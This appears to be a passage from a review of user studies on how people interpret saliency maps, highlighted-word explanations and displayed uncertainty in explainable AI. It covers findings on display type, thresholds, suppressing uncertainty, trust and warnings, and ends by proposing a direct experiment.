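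People shown heatmaps or contours used the detail that masks leave out. The researchers measured overlap as the area shared by the object and the brighter half of the map, divided by the total area they cover. For each 0.1 increase in overlap, people accepted about 0.85 more of the nine versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant shown heatmaps accepted six versions, while another shown masks accepted three. The heatmap viewer seemed to disregard the dim areas around the bear and a dark gap at its waist, whereas the mask cut the bear in two.

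So readers do use the shades, which makes unreliable shades more of a problem. But the experiment found no significant difference between heatmaps and five contours, so there was no evidence that readers benefit from finer gradations. A developer could perhaps use five levels to avoid suggesting false precision. Contours took more mental effort than heatmaps (an average rating of 5.6 compared with 5.0), so five flat colours might be better.

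Participants accepted an average of 3.6 versions of maps that covered too much, compared with 2.4 of maps that covered too little. When maps covered too much, they accepted about four versions with heatmaps and contours, but only 2.6 with masks. This tolerance could hide a serious fault, because if a network relies on both a dog and the grass around it, a map that covers both may satisfy someone who only checks that the dog is highlighted.

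The range of displayed scores mattered too. For masks and contours, people preferred higher thresholds when a map spread beyond the object, presumably because these trimmed the excess. For heatmaps, the score at which the colours began had the strongest effect, while widening the range around the same midpoint changed little. A developer who adjusts the threshold until a map looks right can therefore make a network seem better focused on the object than it is.

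Participants in the study judged alignment, not what the network relied on, so their answers could not be scored as correct or incorrect. The study can therefore show that the display changes people's judgements, but not which display misleads them most. It also tested only Grad-CAM, whose coarse, smooth maps may be easier to read than scattered gradient maps.

### Highlighted words

Saliency maps for text colour each word by its importance score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that the importance readers perceive can differ from the displayed score, even though the colours show it directly. Word length, sentence length, the scores of other words in the sentence and the number of explanations already seen all affected how important online workers thought a word was. The distortions were similar, though not identical, across several tasks, languages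 and visual designs.

The paper also tested two corrections. One adjusts the displayed scores to offset how much a statistical model predicts readers will over- or underestimate them, and the other replaces the coloured words with bar charts. Between them, they could compensate for the effects of word length and repeated exposure. Adjusting the scores works only if the model fits the people who will read the explanations.

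*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect using longer texts from Wikipedia. The effect appeared with both SHAP scores and random scores, so it does not require a meaningful explanation. Capitalisation, a word's grammatical role and the number of sentences a participant had already rated also affected participants' ratings.

These errors are separate from any instability in the scores. Thirty retrained networks could all give a long word a score of 0.4, and readers might still think it more important than a short word with the same score. Readers might also think large regions of an image more important than small ones with the same score, but the experiments on text do not test this.

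### Showing or suppressing uncertainty

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) is the closest test of displayed explanation uncertainty. Participants acted as quality inspectors and accepted or rejected wines with the help of a model's predicted score. Most of them also saw an explanation, in which a bar for each of five chemical properties showed how much that property had raised or lowered the score. Measurements of two properties, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain, so their bars were uncertain too.

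The researchers compared two ways of dealing with this. The first printed the uncertainty beside each bar as a plus-or-minus figure. The second, called suppression, shrank the uncertain bars and moved some of their contribution to the others. In one example, suppression reduced alcohol's contribution from +2.5 to +1.3. Each participant used two versions of the system, with 15 wines for each, and the analysis covered 131 people.

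| Version | Seconds per wine | Correct decisions out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Bars only | 15.3 | 12.6 |
| Bars with uncertainty shown | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Bars with uncertainty suppressed | No significant difference from bars only | 13.9 |

Showing uncertainty took people about 20% longer and did not significantly change their decisions, trust or confidence. Suppressing it improved all three.

The task favoured hiding uncertainty, so this case against showing it is weaker than it seems. The model's score was always on the correct side of the accept/reject threshold, although participants were told it might be wrong. Anyone who followed it every time would have made 15 correct decisions, so there were no model errors for more cautious participants to catch. Wang and colleagues chose this design deliberately and left cases where the model is wrong to future work.

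Suppression also changes what the explanation describes. The ordinary bars approximate how the model used the uncertain reading, whereas the suppressed bars aim to match the output it would have given for the true reading. The prediction still depends on the uncertain reading. If a hospital wants to know whether its network relies on a watermark, shrinking the watermark's score because it is unstable could hide that reliance, though participants in the study could switch back to the original bars.

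Interviews with 12 other people suggest why showing uncertainty had mixed effects. Many said the figures helped them see where the uncertainty in the total score came from, but a few became less certain of their own estimates, even though the uncertainty of the total had not changed. One participant believed that a low level of vinegar taint should improve a wine. The system gave the taint a contribution of −0.1, plus or minus 1.0, and she used the upper end of that range to raise her estimate by a full point. People can therefore use an error range to justify keeping a belief that the explanation contradicts.

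In a pilot study, many people had trouble learning to read violin plots, so the researchers replaced the plots with numbers. Even then, only 147 of the 270 people who attempted the main study passed the screening quiz and finished. The results therefore cover only people who had shown they understood the task, and untrained readers might do worse.

### Trust in maps that show uncertainty

Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, tested what displayed uncertainty does to trust. Their 161 participants rated maps of the United States on which the size of a circle showed a statistic for each state, such as the rate of binge drinking. For about half of the participants, the edges of the circles were also blurred according to how uncertain the figure was. Participants rated how well 12 words, such as "accurate" and "honest",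 described each map. (This is apparently the study behind the ASU News report on blurred map points.)

People trusted maps that showed uncertainty less than plain maps. The odds of a higher trust rating were 0.37 times as high, so someone with a 50% chance of rating a plain map above a given level would have about a 27% chance of doing so for a map with uncertainty. Trust was clearly lower when most states had moderate or high uncertainty. When most states had low uncertainty, trust did not differ significantly from trust in plain maps, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the two were equally trusted.

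The ratings fell most for words such as "correct" and "error-free" and did not change significantly for "fair" and "honest". Marking unstable regions on a heatmap might likewise reduce people's trust in the map more than their trust in its developer, but these results give no reason to expect it to make the developer seem more honest.

Lower trust can be a good result if people trust plain maps too much and the display reduces trust in the least certain ones. Srivastava and colleagues assigned the uncertainty artificially and did not test what people learned from the maps, so their study does not show whether readers had the right amount of trust.

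People may also judge a model by how much uncertainty they see. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested a picture of the uncertainty in a classifier's predictions, not in its explanations. Of the 85 people who said how they used the picture to judge two models, 36 looked at the number of uncertain points. Another 29 checked whether the examples labelled "uncertain" looked difficult. Checking the examples is a better strategy, because people who only count uncertain points will prefer a model whose developer hides them.

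The same study compared 100 people who saw the picture and accuracy figures with 96 who saw only the figures. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly. The paper reports a difference in mistrust as significant, but the p-value of 0.070 is above the usual limit of 0.05.

### Warnings before use

A developer can also tell people in advance that explanations are unstable. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. In their study, 418 people in the United Kingdom judged an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction and the other information, including the map. Other groups saw various examples of the system's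 output without this warning, or no examples.

The warned group differed from the group without examples in how much they trusted individual assessments and how accurate they thought the assessments were. This does not show that the warning caused the difference, because the warned group had also seen examples. The warned group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the same kinds of examples without a warning. The groups' general trust in the system also did not differ after the researchers controlled for how trusting people were to begin with.

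Ventura and colleagues also compared participants' ratings with measures of how well the system had performed. The set of lesions a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched performance, and what they had learned beforehand explained about a further 3%. The match did not improve with experience over the 15 cases. Participants also hardly distinguished between trusting an assessment and thinking it accurate, as the two ratings had a correlation of 0.87.

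The study's warning covered both the prediction and the saliency map, so we can't separate the effects of uncertainty about one from uncertainty about the other. The results suggest that a general statement such as "this map may change" has little effect. Marking the unstable region might work better, because it would show the reader which conclusion to doubt.

### What each outcome reveals

These experiments measured several different things, and only some of them bear on whether a single map misleads people.

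| Outcome | Example | Does it show whether a single map misleads? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the network relied on | Picture or caption, in the study by Kim and colleagues | Yes, if the researchers know the right answer, and especially if they also measure confidence |
| Predicting the network's answers | Cats and horses, in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues | Partly, because someone can read a map correctly and still be unable to apply it to a new image |
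| Accuracy of decisions | Wines, in the study by Wang and colleagues | Partly, because the result also depends on how often the model is right |
| Trust | Geographical maps, in the study by Srivastava and colleagues | Only when compared with how reliable the map is |
| Satisfaction | Three saliency methods, in the study by Kares and colleagues | Hardly, because people can like an unfaithful map |

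By this standard, the captions experiment is the best evidence that single maps can mislead, though it is old and tested only two methods. Most worryingly, people were no less confident when they were wrong. The low accuracy in the cats and horses study is weaker evidence, since people without maps did even worse.

A limited search found no experiment that showed readers a saliency map or attention map with the explanation's uncertainty displayed on it. The wine study tested uncertain explanations, but it used five bars instead of a map, and the uncertainty came from noisy measurements, not from retraining or random sampling. The structured attention graphs of Shitole and colleagues are similar in form, but their regions are all correct at the same time, so people's success with them does not show that people can interpret displayed uncertainty.

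A direct test could adapt the captions experiment. Researchers could train 30 networks in the same way, and perhaps 12 would come to rely on the caption. One group of readers would see a map from a single network, another the average map with hatching over unstable regions, and a third four randomly chosen maps. Each reader would estimate how many of the 30 networks rely on the caption and say how confident they are. If readers with a single map confidently answered "all" or "none" and the others came closer to 12, the other two displays would have corrected a false impression.

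### Benefits and reading time

Until someone runs such a test, developers have to weigh the extra time readers need against a benefit that nobody has measured. In the wine study, showing uncertainty added three seconds to each decision, and it would probably add more for a heatmap with thousands of scores. The benefit depends on how often an unstable map would otherwise lead someone to a wrong conclusion.

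Suppose readers make an error with 2% of maps, and marking uncertainty prevents half of these errors. A reader would then avoid one error per 100 maps but spend five more minutes reading them. That is worthwhile for a doctor examining retinal photographs, but perhaps not for someone sorting holiday pictures. The benefit would disappear if the marks also led the doctor to reject one sound conclusion per 100 maps and both kinds of error were equally harmful.

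A tool could save time by marking only the maps whose variation would change the conclusion, for example when the watermark is important in some training runs and irrelevant in others. If one map in ten needed a mark, the extra reading time would fall from five minutes per 100 maps to 30 seconds. But the tool would have to detect nearly all such maps, because readers would trust the unmarked ones.
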